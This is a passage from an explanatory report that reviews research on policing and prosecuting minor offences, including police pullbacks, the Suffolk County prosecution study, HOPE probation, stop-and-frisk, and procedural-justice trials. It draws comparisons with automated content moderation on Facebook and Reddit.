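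Serious crime did not rise measurably. Cho and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than 3.6 percent in the first month and 4.6 percent in the second. They also looked for a point beyond which fewer arrests would lead to more crime, and found none even where arrests fell by more than 30 percent or stayed low for five months or longer.

Frightened officers might also record fewer crimes, which would hide an increase. Cho and colleagues therefore collected records of 911 calls from 56 cities and found that people did not call more often. Officers were no less likely to write a report after a call. Fatal traffic accidents, which are almost always reported, did not increase either.

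Cho and colleagues' evidence is better than New York's, but it covers a small, brief change. By Corman and Mocan's estimates, a 10 percent cut in misdemeanour arrests would raise robbery by about 3 percent. Robbery is a small part of serious crime, so an effect of that size would fit easily within Cho and colleagues' margin of error. Their results are evidence against a large short-run effect of minor arrests, but they don't rule out a small one.

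Gun violence rose after other police pullbacks, according to two studies cited by Chalfin and colleagues, Cheng and Long (2018) and Devi and Fryer (2020). Cho and colleagues class these among studies of police under heightened public scrutiny, when victims and residents may also lose trust in the police. If violence rises after a scandal, fewer arrests or lost trust may be responsible. The killing of an officer, by contrast, attracts little public attention, judging by Google searches.

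More officers on the street reduce serious crime, according to a large body of research that both papers cite. Cho and colleagues found a weaker link between arrests and crime than earlier studies found between police numbers and crime. The presence of officers may therefore deter robbery even without arrests for minor offenses such as public drinking.

### Dropping minor cases in Boston

Bratton and Kohler-Hausmann disagree about how punishment changes the person who receives it, and police pullbacks do not show this. In *Misdemeanor Prosecution*, Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2021) tested a closely related question, which is what happens to people accused of a minor offence if the prosecutor drops the case. They studied cases in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston.

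Prosecutors don't drop cases at random, so simply comparing defendants whose cases were dropped with those who were prosecuted would mislead. In Suffolk County, however, chance largely decides which prosecutor handles a case. Supervisors assign assistant prosecutors to courtrooms according to who is available, and each prosecutor gets a large stack of files that day and quickly decides which to pursue. Defendants cannot ask for a different prosecutor, and prosecutors cannot choose their cases. Agan and colleagues studied 67,060 cases from 2004 to 2018, including driving violations, drug possession, disorder and petty theft. They excluded cases involving violence, firearms or felonies. Prosecutors dropped about a fifth of the cases, and the most lenient were about 17 percentage points more likely to drop a case than the strictest.

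The calculation resembles the one for Facebook's deletion threshold. Suppose a strict prosecutor drops 15 of every 100 cases and a lenient one drops 25. Their defendants are alike on average, so 10 of the lenient prosecutor's 100 defendants avoid prosecution only because of who was on duty. If 3 fewer of her 100 defendants face a new criminal complaint within two years, those 10 people must account for the difference. Dropping their cases lowered their average risk by 3 in 10, or 30 percentage points.

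Agan and colleagues estimated that about 55 percent of these borderline defendants would have faced a new complaint if prosecuted, and that dropping the case cut that share by 29 percentage points, or 53 percent. It also cut the number of new complaints by 60 percent, and the benefit was still there six years later.

The estimate applies only to borderline defendants, whom a lenient prosecutor would let go and a strict one would charge. They make up about a tenth of the sample, and they are younger and less likely to have recent convictions than other defendants. The result gives no direct information about defendants whom every prosecutor would charge, perhaps because they have repeatedly stolen from the same shop.

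Comparing prosecutors also leaves out general deterrence, the effect that punishing some people has on everyone else. Someone thinking of stealing a coat cannot know whether she would get a strict or a lenient prosecutor if she were caught, so the difference between them cannot affect her decision. If the county announced that it would drop every shoplifting case, she might steal the coat, and the comparison would not detect that.

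Rachael Rollins became district attorney in January 2019, after promising that her office would normally not prosecute a range of nonviolent misdemeanours. The share of cases dropped rose by about 6 percentage points, and Agan and colleagues found no apparent increase in reported crime. They also estimated that, among the additional people spared prosecution, the policy cut the share who faced a new complaint within a year by 59 percentage points. That estimate is too large to take at face value, because only 30 percent of prosecuted defendants in that period faced a new complaint within a year. The pandemic may be part of the explanation, since it began during many defendants' follow-up year. Police may also have stopped filing complaints that they expected the office to drop.

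Agan and colleagues think the main reason for the benefit is that these defendants avoided a criminal record. In Massachusetts, if a prosecutor drops a case before the formal hearing, the charge never enters the statewide database, which some employers can consult. Anyone formally charged gets an entry, whatever the outcome. 73 percent of prosecuted cases ended without a conviction, and only about 3 percent of prosecuted defendants went to jail. Among people with no previous record, dropping the case reduced the chance of a new complaint by 81 percent. Among people who already had a record, it made no clear difference, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect differs between the two groups.

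A record could also lead to more complaints without any change in behaviour, because officers can see it from their cars and may be less forgiving. Agan and colleagues think behaviour did change, because the effect was clearest for crimes with victims, where officers have less choice about whether to act. They could not rule out that police attention explained part of the result.

The study has two technical weaknesses. The main analysis excludes two-thirds of the relevant cases because the office had not recorded the prosecutor's name. When Agan and colleagues filled many of the gaps by working out who had probably been on duty, they got almost the same answer. The method's assumptions also failed a statistical check in three of the nine courts. Neither problem seems large enough to account for the whole 53 percent reduction, but the true effect could be smaller.

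Everyone in the study had already been accused of an offence, so the study does not show that police should ignore minor offences. It compares a light response, in which someone gets a court date and the matter then ends, with a heavier one that leaves a permanent record. Agan and colleagues also cite research in which penalties for traffic violations and drunk driving, which do not usually create a criminal record, reduced repeat offences. Likewise, a warning from an automated moderator could be useful in itself but become harmful when it counts against the user for years. An operator could let warnings expire quickly and hide them from anyone else who judges the account.

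### A few days in jail for every violation

In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), a programme that punished every probation violation at once, usually with a few days in jail. People on probation serve their sentence at home on condition that they obey rules such as staying off drugs and meeting a probation officer. Before HOPE, officers often overlooked violations for months, until a judge lost patience and sent the person to prison for years.

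Participants first attended a hearing at which the judge explained what would happen if they broke a rule. They then took frequent random drug tests. Anyone who failed one went into custody immediately and saw a judge two days later. Missing an appointment led to an immediate arrest warrant. Penalties grew if violations continued, but most people stayed on probation.

Hawken and Kleiman (2009) argued in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* that crime attracts impulsive people, who respond more to a small penalty that is immediate and certain than to a large one that may never come. They quoted James Q. Wilson, who pointed out that no parent threatens a child with "a 50-50 chance nine months from now of being grounded".

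In October 2007, a computer randomly assigned 493 probationers in Honolulu, 330 to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. They averaged about 17 previous arrests. Over the following year, the HOPE group missed 9 percent of their appointments and failed 13 percent of their drug tests, while the ordinary probation group missed 23 percent and failed 46 percent. The HOPE group was also less than half as likely to be rearrested. Hawken and Kleiman reported that judges at first differed in how many days of jail they imposed, but that longer stays did not lead to fewer violations.

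By 2015, 28 states had started HOPE or a similar program. In 2011, the US government awarded a grant for a larger trial, which involved 1,504 people in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports the results.

| | Honolulu, HOPE | Honolulu, ordinary probation | Four counties, HOPE | Four counties, ordinary probation |
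|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

In the four counties, none of these differences was statistically significant, and 28 percent of the HOPE group had a new conviction, compared with 26 percent of those on ordinary probation. Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, because the counties generally followed the model closely. Rearrest rates in Honolulu and the four counties differed greatly for the HOPE groups but were about the same for people on ordinary probation, though the trials may not have counted arrests over the same length of time. This is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that results might depend on how good ordinary probation already was.

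In Honolulu the benefits seem to have lasted. *Hopeful Approach*, an article on the institute's website, reports that HOPE participants still had fewer returns to prison in a 76-month follow-up. But the wider evidence is discouraging. Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, combined 24 evaluations and found an average effect on reoffending of −0.058, where zero means no effect, which they described as statistically significant but small.

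Making punishment certain made people more likely to obey the rules that officers were checking. In the four counties, 30 percent of the HOPE group missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44 percent of the others. The HOPE group was also more likely to pay its fees, but other crime did not fall. An automated moderator that reliably deletes insults might reduce insults without making anyone less likely to send a threat. That inference is loose, because most people who post insults don't have criminal histories like those of these probationers, and deleting a comment is a far milder punishment than a weekend in jail.

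Checking people more closely also makes their behaviour look worse. The National Institute of Justice reports that 89 percent of the HOPE group violated a condition of probation, against 82 percent of the comparison group, probably in part because officers tested the HOPE group more often. Similarly, a platform that introduces a better classifier may record more violations even if its users' behaviour hasn't changed.

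Making punishment certain in Hawaii also created extra work for court staff, who complained about it, and for the police, who had to serve the warrants. According to Civil Beat's *Honolulu Prosecutor's Tenacious Push for a Different Kind of Probation* (2024), the state largely stopped using HOPE during the pandemic, when courts were reluctant to fill the jails, and Alm, now Honolulu's chief prosecutor, has been trying to revive it. The state's judiciary opposed a 2023 bill to restore it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Testimony for Senate Bill No. 223, Relating to Probation* (2023) includes the objection that fixed jail terms for particular violations would stop judges from deciding each case on its merits. Another bill, introduced in 2025, died in May 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2025).

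Software removes most of the expense, since it can check every post and respond within seconds, but the judges' objection still applies. HOPE's rules were also unusually easy to apply, because a urine test or a missed appointment leaves little to interpret. A judge had explained the rules to every participant beforehand, whereas many social media users have never had the rules explained to them.

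### Sparing rule-breakers in North Carolina

In 2011 North Carolina reduced the punishment for technical violations, which are breaches of probation rules such as failing to pay a fee or using drugs. Until then, many people went to prison for them. Rose (2021), in *Who Gets a Second Chance?*, compared people who began probation before and after the reform. His control group was people convicted of similar offences whose probation was unsupervised, so nobody enforced technical rules against them.

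Before the reform, courts sent 15 percent of supervised probationers to prison for technical violations in their first year. The reform lowered that share by 5.3 percentage points, and the share arrested for a new crime rose by 2.0 points. Dividing 2.0 by 5.3 gives about 38 percent, close to Rose's own estimate that 37 percent of the people spared prison were later arrested.

Rose found that releasing these people was enough to account for the whole increase in arrests. A person in prison cannot rob a shop in town, so arrests would rise even if the reform changed nobody's behaviour. The increase alone therefore does not show that the threat of prison had been deterring crime. When Rose used a more flexible model that allowed for changes in behaviour, he found only small ones. The risk of drug violations and unpaid fees went down slightly after the penalties became lighter. Rose notes that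 this agrees with several randomised trials in which stricter supervision usually did not change probationers' behaviour.

Minor violations were therefore mainly useful as a warning sign. People who broke technical rules were about 10 percentage points more likely than the average probationer to be arrested later. But nearly two-thirds of the people the reform spared were not arrested, and the old policy had missed about 94 percent of those who went on to offend. For every $100 the state spent on imprisoning rule-breakers, it saved only $35 on imprisoning them for later crimes. Rose calculates that the policy was worth its cost only if preventing one arrest was worth at least about $40,000 to society.

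Technical violations were also a much less accurate warning sign for black probationers. Among the people spared prison, police later arrested 56 percent of non-black probationers but only 31 percent of black probationers, close to the average for all black probationers. Before the reform, black probationers who would not have reoffended were about three times as likely to go to prison for a technical violation as non-black probationers who also would not have. Rose found no sign that officers caused this gap by treating people differently. Courts punished black and other probationers equally for breaking the same rule, and the gap was just as visible for violations that the system detected automatically. The reform removed the racial gap in imprisonment for technical violations and changed the gap in reoffending little.

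An automated system could reproduce this problem even if it applied its rules with perfect consistency. Suppose a platform suspends users with several minor strikes because they are more likely to make threats later. If one group breaks a minor rule more often for reasons unrelated to threats, the platform will suspend more of that group's harmless members, and more certain enforcement will increase the number further.

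In North Carolina, rules about fees and fines were the worst at identifying future offenders, and Rose estimated that courts would have done better at catching them if they had stopped imprisoning people for unpaid fees. Rules about drug use and reporting to an officer were better at this. A platform that uses minor violations to look for dangerous users would need to check each rule separately and stop counting strikes for any rule that does not predict serious harm.

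## What enforcement does to trust and to the people punished

In Suffolk County, dropping a borderline defendant's case made him less likely to face a new complaint, so punishment can harm the person punished. A criminal record is one way it might do so, and researchers have also looked for effects on trust in the police, health and schooling. Lost trust could also increase crime, because Tyler's theory implies that people who no longer see the police as legitimate are more willing to break the law and less willing to help officers.

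### Young men and street stops

Between 2004 and 2012, New York's police made about 4.4 million stops, many of them to enforce trespass and other quality-of-life laws. Tyler, Fagan and Geller (2014), in *Street Stops and Police Legitimacy*, studied how these stops affected young men, whom officers stopped most. They interviewed 1,261 men aged 18 to 26 by telephone and chose more of them from neighbourhoods with many stops. They scored police legitimacy from 1 to 4 by combining trust in the police, a sense of obligation to obey them and a belief that officers share one's values.

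Men the police had stopped in the past year, on foot or in a car, averaged 2.84 on this scale, and the others averaged 2.93. This small gap may understate the effect of stops, because officers had stopped 85 percent of the sample at some point, and even men who haven't been stopped can see their friends searched. Beliefs about how the police behaved in the neighbourhood explained about 29 percent of the variation in legitimacy, while men's own stops explained about 15 percent.

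How officers behaved during stops mattered more to men's opinions of the police than how often officers stopped them. Men who described threats, force or humiliation saw the police as less legitimate. Once Tyler and colleagues controlled for whether a man thought officers had treated him fairly and lawfully, the amount of contact no longer predicted his opinion of the police.

The more often officers had stopped a man, the less fair and lawful he considered the stop he remembered best. He may have become more sceptical of their reasons, or he may have become more hostile and been treated worse in return. Fairness mattered about as much to men with more than ten stops as to men with one, but the men with more than ten reported less of it. This is a reason to doubt that officers can stop people as often as they like if they are polite about it.

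These findings all come from a single interview with each man. Someone who already disliked the police may remember an ordinary stop as an insult, which would produce the same pattern even if stops did not change anyone's opinion of the police.

### Health and schooling

In 2014 Amanda Geller and colleagues reported that young men in New York who had more contact with the police, and more intrusive contact, also had more symptoms of anxiety and trauma. *Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023) combined 40 studies of pedestrian stops, most of them American. The odds of a mental health problem were 46 percent higher among people the police had stopped, and the odds of a physical health problem were 36 percent higher. If 20 percent of people who have not been stopped have a mental health problem, odds 46 percent higher correspond to about 27 percent of people who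 have been stopped. The difference in mental health was considerably larger for young people than for adults. People who had been stopped also had a lower opinion of the police and admitted to more offending.

These comparisons have the same weakness as the New York survey. Officers are more likely to stop someone who is behaving strangely or who commits crimes, and many of the studies could not show whether the stop or the problem came first. Petersen and colleagues found only one randomised trial among the 40 studies, and it measured crime.

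Petersen and colleagues also found that crime fell by 13 percent in places where police made more stops, relative to comparison areas, and by 7 percent nearby. So the harms may fall on the people officers question, while everyone on the street benefits if robberies decline. The researchers declined to recommend stops over other tactics, because problem-oriented policing and hot-spot patrols generally reduce crime more, often without these harms.

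The evidence on schooling is better, because it follows the same children over time. The NYPD started Operation Impact on a smaller scale in 2003. From January 2004, it sent about 1,500 recent police academy graduates to high-crime areas called impact zones. Supervisors encouraged them to make many stops and enforce the law on minor offences. In the zones, pedestrian stops rose by 33 percent and misdemeanour arrests by 11 percent, while felony arrests stayed about the same. The NYPD added, moved or removed zones roughly every six months.

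Legewie and Fagan (2019), in *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, used these changes as a natural experiment covering more than 285,000 black and Hispanic pupils aged 9 to 15. They compared changes in test scores in areas where a zone was operating with changes in areas that were zones at a different time. For example, if the average score falls by 5 points in one area when it becomes a zone, and by 1 point over the same period in an area that will become a zone two years later, the estimated effect is a fall of 4 points.

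A year in a zone lowered the English scores of 15-year-old black boys by about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. That is a fifth of the gap between black and white pupils. The effect was close to zero at ages 9 and 10 and grew as boys got older. Maths scores showed a similar pattern but fell less. Legewie and Fagan found no discernible effect on black girls or on Hispanic pupils, whom the police stopped less often.

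Crime probably does not explain the drop in scores, although the police put zones where violence was rising. Boys' scores showed no decline in the two years before an area became a zone. Violent crime also lowered the scores of most groups by similar amounts, so it does not explain why only older black boys did worse. Their scores fell even though violent crime in the zones dropped to about 5 percent below the level in comparison areas, which should have helped pupils.

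The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only pupils up to the eighth grade take these tests, so most of the 15-year-olds had probably repeated a year, and boys who were already struggling may have been more vulnerable than others their age. It is also unclear how policing lowered the scores. Black boys in the zones missed roughly one more day of school a year, which is too little to explain much, and their trust in their schools did not change. Legewie and Fagan suspect that stress and fear played a part, but had no health records to test this.

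### Unequal costs and unequal benefits

Black and Hispanic people suffer most of this harm. Tyler and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2006 New York's police stopped about 80 percent of the city's black 16- and 17-year-olds at least once, compared with 38 percent of Hispanic and 10 percent of white teenagers the same age. *Maintaining disorder*, a study of policing and psychiatric hospitalisation, reports that police nationwide have stopped about 21 percent of black boys and 8.6 percent of white boys two or more times. A federal court later found that New York's stop programme had violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and the guarantee of equal protection.

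The number of minor cases has fallen since then, and New York has decriminalised possessing small amounts of marijuana, an offence for which it once arrested many black and Hispanic residents. But a report by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that the disparity hardly changed. Between 2016 and 2022, black and Latino people made up just under half of the city's population but more than 80 percent of those facing low-level charges. The figure does not show how much of the gap comes from officers' choices, from where they patrol or from differences in behaviour. Rose found with probation in North Carolina that even a rule officials apply evenly can punish one group's harmless members far more often than another's.

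Black Americans also gain most when police prevent murders. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) studied 242 American cities between 1981 and 2018. Cities may hire officers when crime rises, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the paper used two other methods. One relied on the timing of federal grants for hiring officers, and the other used a second, independent count of each city's officers to correct errors in the first count.

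By these estimates, hiring 10 to 17 more officers prevents one homicide a year. The per capita benefit is about twice as large for black residents as for white residents. Arrests for serious crimes also fall as police forces grow, with a drop four to six times as large for black suspects, so larger forces may narrow the racial gap in long prison sentences.

But each additional officer also makes 7 to 22 more arrests a year for low-level offences, such as disorderly conduct, drinking violations and drug possession. That is roughly 120 to 220 extra minor arrests for every life saved, depending on the estimation method. Relative to population, the increase in arrests for drug possession and drinking violations was 2.5 to 3 times as large for black residents as for white residents. For low-level arrests as a whole, the racial difference was not statistically significant, but the arrest records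 count most Hispanic people as white, which probably hides some of the difference.

The lives saved may not be due to these minor arrests. Serious crime and arrests for it both fell, so Chalfin and colleagues think larger forces work mainly by deterring offenders. They did not test what would happen if a city hired the officers but told them to make fewer minor arrests. John MacDonald and colleagues found that the extra officers in Operation Impact accounted for part of the fall in crime there, but that pedestrian stops did not play an important role. If that holds elsewhere, a city could keep much of the benefit while reducing the harm to people its officers would otherwise have stopped.

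### Whether lost legitimacy leads to crime

In the New York survey, 30 percent of men with below-average views of police legitimacy admitted to recent criminal activity, compared with 15 percent of the others. Men who saw the police as legitimate were also more willing to report crimes, help investigators and serve on a jury. The link remained after Tyler and colleagues controlled for the men's arrest records and fear of crime.

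The difference between 30 and 15 percent has at least three possible explanations. A man may offend because he has lost respect for the police. He may have lost respect for them because he sells stolen phones and they keep arresting him. Or something else, such as a violent home, may have made him both distrustful and more likely to offend. Controlling for arrest records helps only partly, because some offenders have never been caught. Tyler and colleagues acknowledged that the causal direction was uncertain.

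The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep questioned the theory that people are more likely to obey the law when the police treat them fairly. They argued that earlier research had not ruled out the possibility that people who already respect the law see officers as fairer. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they concluded that nobody had shown that fair treatment reduces crime, though they found encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes. They thought the police should treat people fairly for its own sake, and that supporters of the theory should promise less about obedience to the law. In *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, Thacher accepted that people who think the police are fair also tend to see them as legitimate, but found little evidence that efforts to make policing fairer substantially improve cooperation. The US National Academies' committee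 on proactive policing concluded in 2018 that there was too little rigorous research to say whether fair treatment changes attitudes or reduces crime.

Experiments can separate some of these explanations. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read about a respectful officer or a rude one, then ask what they think of the police. Because the assignment is random, differences in the answers cannot come from what people thought beforehand. Trinkner and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, included such an experiment in a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly, to examine Nagin and Telep's objection. Posch, in a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, used a Scottish police trial and several online experiments, and concluded that fair treatment was central to people's responses. But reading about a rude officer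 is a much weaker experience than being thrown against a wall by one, and a vignette cannot show whether the reader later commits a crime.

Evaluations of real police work give mixed results. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a review of 28 studies in which officers were trained in fair treatment or used it in some other way. With fair treatment, the odds that people reported complying or cooperating with the police were 62 percent higher, and the odds that they reported satisfaction or confidence were 75 percent higher. The 58 percent increase for legitimacy was not statistically significant, because only seven evaluations had measured it. Fair treatment may improve legitimacy about as much as other attitudes, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Complying with an officer during an encounter is also different from obeying the law afterwards.

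Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested the theory where police and residents meet most often. They chose 120 high-crime residential street segments, 40 each in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, and randomly assigned half to officers who had 40 hours of training in listening to people, making neutral decisions, showing respect and explaining their motives. Officers on the other streets had half a day of training on hot spots policing. Both groups patrolled their streets for nine months.

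Observers who did not know which officers had received the training joined 129 shifts and saw the trained officers listen more and show much less disrespect. The trained officers also made over 60 percent fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets was 14 percent lower than on the comparison streets during the trial. Afterwards the gap was about 10 percent and not statistically significant.

Contrary to Tyler's theory, Weisburd and colleagues found no change in residents' views of police legitimacy, on their own street or across the city. If the training did reduce crime, it must have done so without increasing legitimacy. Their explanation for the unchanged attitudes is that residents still met untrained officers, who provided about 40 to 50 percent of the policing on those streets.

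It is also possible that crime did not fall. Officers decide which incidents to record, and officers who make fewer arrests may write fewer reports. Calls from the public, which officers don't control, were 9 percent lower on the trained officers' streets, a difference that could be due to chance. But the estimated fall in recorded crime was larger than average in Cambridge, where neither group made many arrests.

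Residents near the trained officers were less likely to say that police harassed people or used too much force. The finding on force is statistically significant only on a lenient one-sided test, which can detect a change in only one direction. On the usual two-sided test, its p-value would be about 0.06, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

In the trial, arrests fell by more than 60 percent and crime did not rise, which may be the most useful result for disputes about minor offences. This and the pullbacks after an officer's death both suggest that police can patrol a street without arresting so many people. But the trial included only 28 officers. Both groups also patrolled for about the same time, so it does not show what happens when patrols disappear.

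### What residents want

People who resent how the police treat them may still want the police to keep order. In the New York survey, black and Hispanic respondents saw the police as more legitimate when they thought officers were effective against crime. Perceived effectiveness made no clear difference for white respondents, who mostly live in safer areas. But respondents tended to rate the police as less effective where they reported more stops and rougher treatment. Similarly, in the 2014 poll, most black New Yorkers supported broken windows enforcement and nearly all condemned the treatment of Eric Garner.

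The Brennan Center, which wants fewer minor prosecutions, acknowledges that since the pandemic many city residents have seen or perceived more petty theft, open drug use and fare evasion, and that calls for stronger enforcement have grown. Ignoring minor offences would therefore have drawbacks even if robbery stayed at the same level.

In its review of proactive policing, the National Academies' committee found that people the police had personally stopped or targeted tended to have worse attitudes towards the police and worse health, though the studies were too weak to show that policing was the cause. Community problem-solving did not appear to damage trust. Residents were usually somewhat more satisfied with the police afterwards, at least in the short term, and signs of a backlash were rare.

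One study in St. Louis County, Missouri, tested extra patrols in some high-crime residential areas and problem-solving in others. According to *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, a review of such programmes, calls to the police fell by 5 percent with the patrols and by 7 percent with problem-solving. Residents in the areas with extra patrols soon trusted the police less than a control group did, and thought them less fair. Problem-solving had no such effect. In the longer term, residents in both kinds of area were more willing to cooperate with the police than before, so the early loss of trust may not have been permanent.

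Surveys of whole neighbourhoods can also miss harm to the people most affected. Petersen and colleagues found that stops did not change a community's average opinion of the police, even though the people officers had stopped thought worse of the police. If officers stop 5 percent of residents and those residents lose all confidence in the police, the neighbourhood average will barely change.

### Mistakes, rough treatment and records

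Enforcement can harm people by punishing them when they did nothing wrong, treating them roughly or leaving them with a lasting record. Researchers often treat these as a single harm, but each has a different remedy.

New York's police stopped many people who had done nothing wrong. Only about one in nine stops led to an arrest or a summons, about one in five appears to have lacked a legal basis, and officers found a gun in roughly one in 900. An innocent person who is stopped loses time and privacy even if the officer is courteous. Training officers to be more polite would not prevent that loss, but requiring stronger grounds for suspicion would prevent some of the stops.

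An automated moderator can cause this harm too. It can delete a harmless joke or suspend someone who broke no rule, and it can repeat the same mistake with everyone who uses a particular phrase. A person on the street can at least try to explain before the officer acts, but a user usually learns of the decision only after the software has made it, and may lose access to her account until someone reviews her appeal.

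Rough treatment includes force, threats and insults, and it can harm guilty people as well as innocent ones. In the New York survey, it was the aspect of men's own stops most closely linked to seeing the police as less legitimate. Software can't use physical force, and a platform can make every notice polite. If much of the anxiety that follows a stop comes from physical fear, deleting a comment should cause far less anxiety, so applying the health findings to platforms would require direct evidence.

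But Tyler's idea of fair treatment also requires authorities to listen and to explain themselves. A polite message saying only that a post "violated our standards" doesn't explain the decision, and users may not feel heard if another program rejects their appeal within seconds. The men in the New York survey also considered stops less fair the more often they were stopped. Users who receive a dozen small penalties from a platform might likewise come to see them as less fair, even if each message is courteous.

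A record can harm people long after the encounter. The Brennan Center reported in 2020 that a misdemeanour conviction was associated with 16 percent lower annual earnings on average. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between people with and without convictions. The Suffolk County study largely avoided this problem, so it is stronger evidence.

An automated system can record a strike against an account with far less work than any court needs to create a record. The harm depends on who can see the strike, how long it lasts and what it leads to. An employer cannot normally look up a Facebook user's deleted comments, so a strike that only the platform can see should do much less damage than a criminal charge. The damage would be greater if companies shared their records, or if the account were someone's main way of finding customers.

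## How people behave after an automated moderator acts

Deleting someone's comment is a much milder penalty than arresting them for jumping a turnstile, which may mean a night in a cell and the loss of a day's pay. Research on policing can therefore suggest how people might respond to an automated moderator, but only studies of platforms can show their actual responses.

### What differs between an arrest and a deletion

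An officer who finds a man drinking on his steps can ignore him, tell him to pour the drink away or arrest him, depending partly on how the conversation goes. An automated moderator takes the action the operator has set for a comment's score, and the commenter cannot change the outcome by talking to it.

Leaving is also much easier online. A New Yorker who resents the police would have to move to avoid them, whereas a Reddit user can stop visiting a community or open another account. Enforcement can therefore drive away people who might have learned the rule. Researchers can also overestimate how well it works, because some people who seem to have stopped breaking the rules have only gone elsewhere.

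Platforms have mostly copied the law's system of graduated penalties. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, point out that the police have a legitimacy as agents of the state that a private company may lack. They also argue that fair treatment matters partly because it shows people that they belong to a group, and users may not feel that they share a group with a platform. So Tyler's theory of procedural justice could fail online even if it is right about the police.

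Researchers working with Twitter surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken its rules. One in ten did not know that Twitter had rules. Nearly a third had thought their tweet was appropriate, 18.5 percent said they were defending themselves or someone else, and one in ten had lost their temper. Only 1.6 percent said they had wanted to harm someone, though few people would admit that to the company that had punished them. Deterrence assumes that people know the rule and weigh the penalty, which many of these users had not done. A warning might help them mainly by telling them what the rule is.

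### Deletion on Facebook

The Facebook study covered 412 million public comments that American adults wrote between June and August 2022, under an older version of Facebook's moderation. The rule it examined banned violence and incitement, so the study is not a pure test of enforcing minor rules.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared comments just above the deletion threshold with comments just below it. The people who wrote the two groups of comments should be alike on average. A wider band around the threshold includes more comments but makes the groups less alike, so the researchers gave less weight to comments further from the threshold. If the band extends 0.05 on each side, a comment 0.01 away counts as 0.8 of a comment and one 0.04 away as 0.2.

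The table shows how deleting a comment changed its author's later behavior. A violation here is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted. First-time offenders received a warning, and repeat offenders also lost the right to post for a day.

| Days after the deletion | Violations, first-time offenders | Comments and posts, first-time offenders | Violations, repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12 | −4.6 | −0.11 |
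| 14 | −0.14 | −5.7 | −0.16 |
| 21 | −0.20 | −4.0 (not significant) | −0.17 (not significant) |
| 28 | −0.19 | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.28 |

First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 violations in the following week, so deletion roughly halved the number. Part of that drop came from users commenting less, since deletion also cut their commenting by about a third. By four weeks, the difference in commenting was small enough that chance could explain it, but the drop in violations remained. The figures are running totals, so more than half of the benefit came in the first week. Over 28 days, Facebook prevented about one violation for every five deletions. Comparisons between time periods are rough because fewer users had a full four weeks of data.

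The study detected little additional effect from the one-day ban. Repeat offenders responded about as much as first-time offenders, although the two groups may differ in other ways. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) found that Wikipedia users blocked for more than a day were no less likely to break the rules again than users with shorter blocks. But 30 percent of the users with longer blocks quit within a month, compared with 24 percent of those with shorter ones. Administrators probably give longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide some deterrent effect. Still, both studies' results on repeat violations resemble Hawken and Kleiman's finding in Honolulu that longer jail stays did not reduce violations.

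In the Facebook study, hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author's behaviour. For first-time offenders, the data rule out a reduction of more than about 0.01 violations in the following week, less than a tenth of the effect of deletion. The Nextdoor trials, which hid posts without telling their authors, also found no change in behaviour. People cannot learn from an action they don't know about, so the warning may matter more than the loss of the comment. The Facebook study cannot confirm this, because every deletion came with a warning and Facebook hid milder comments than it deleted.

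Deletion also changed the rest of the discussion. In threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, it led to about 13 fewer later comments and 0.95 fewer violations. Similar threads just below the deletion threshold averaged about 28 comments and 1.5 violations. Violations still fell by 0.88 when Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left out the original author. They found no clear effect in longer threads, but they had far fewer of them, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

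Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that deleting a comment can stop a conversation from going wrong, which fits Cheng's finding that people who read troll comments write more troll comments themselves. But a thread with half as many comments should have about half as many violations anyway, and that alone would account for roughly three-quarters of the drop in violations. The comments just below the deletion threshold were already hidden from most readers, so other users can hardly have been reacting to the comment itself. Perhaps the warned author stopped coming back to argue, so the others had less to reply to, but the study did not test this.

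Facebook used the same software to choose whom to punish and to identify who later broke the rule, so an author who learned to spell a threat in a way the classifier missed would count as reformed. Instagram users have evaded moderation in a similar way. After the platform banned 17 tags that promoted eating disorders, users invented variants of them, and the posts under the new tags were more harmful than before.

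Facebook's warning was immediate and private, and the alternative to deleting a comment was usually hiding it, so the Facebook study compared two light responses. Its results therefore don't necessarily conflict with those from Suffolk County, where prosecuting borderline defendants made them more likely to face a new complaint.

### Removal by human moderators

On Reddit's ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examines 22,788 comments that the community's volunteer moderators removed by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. A moderator usually replied in public, gave the reason and explained how to appeal. A third removal within six months led to a temporary ban.

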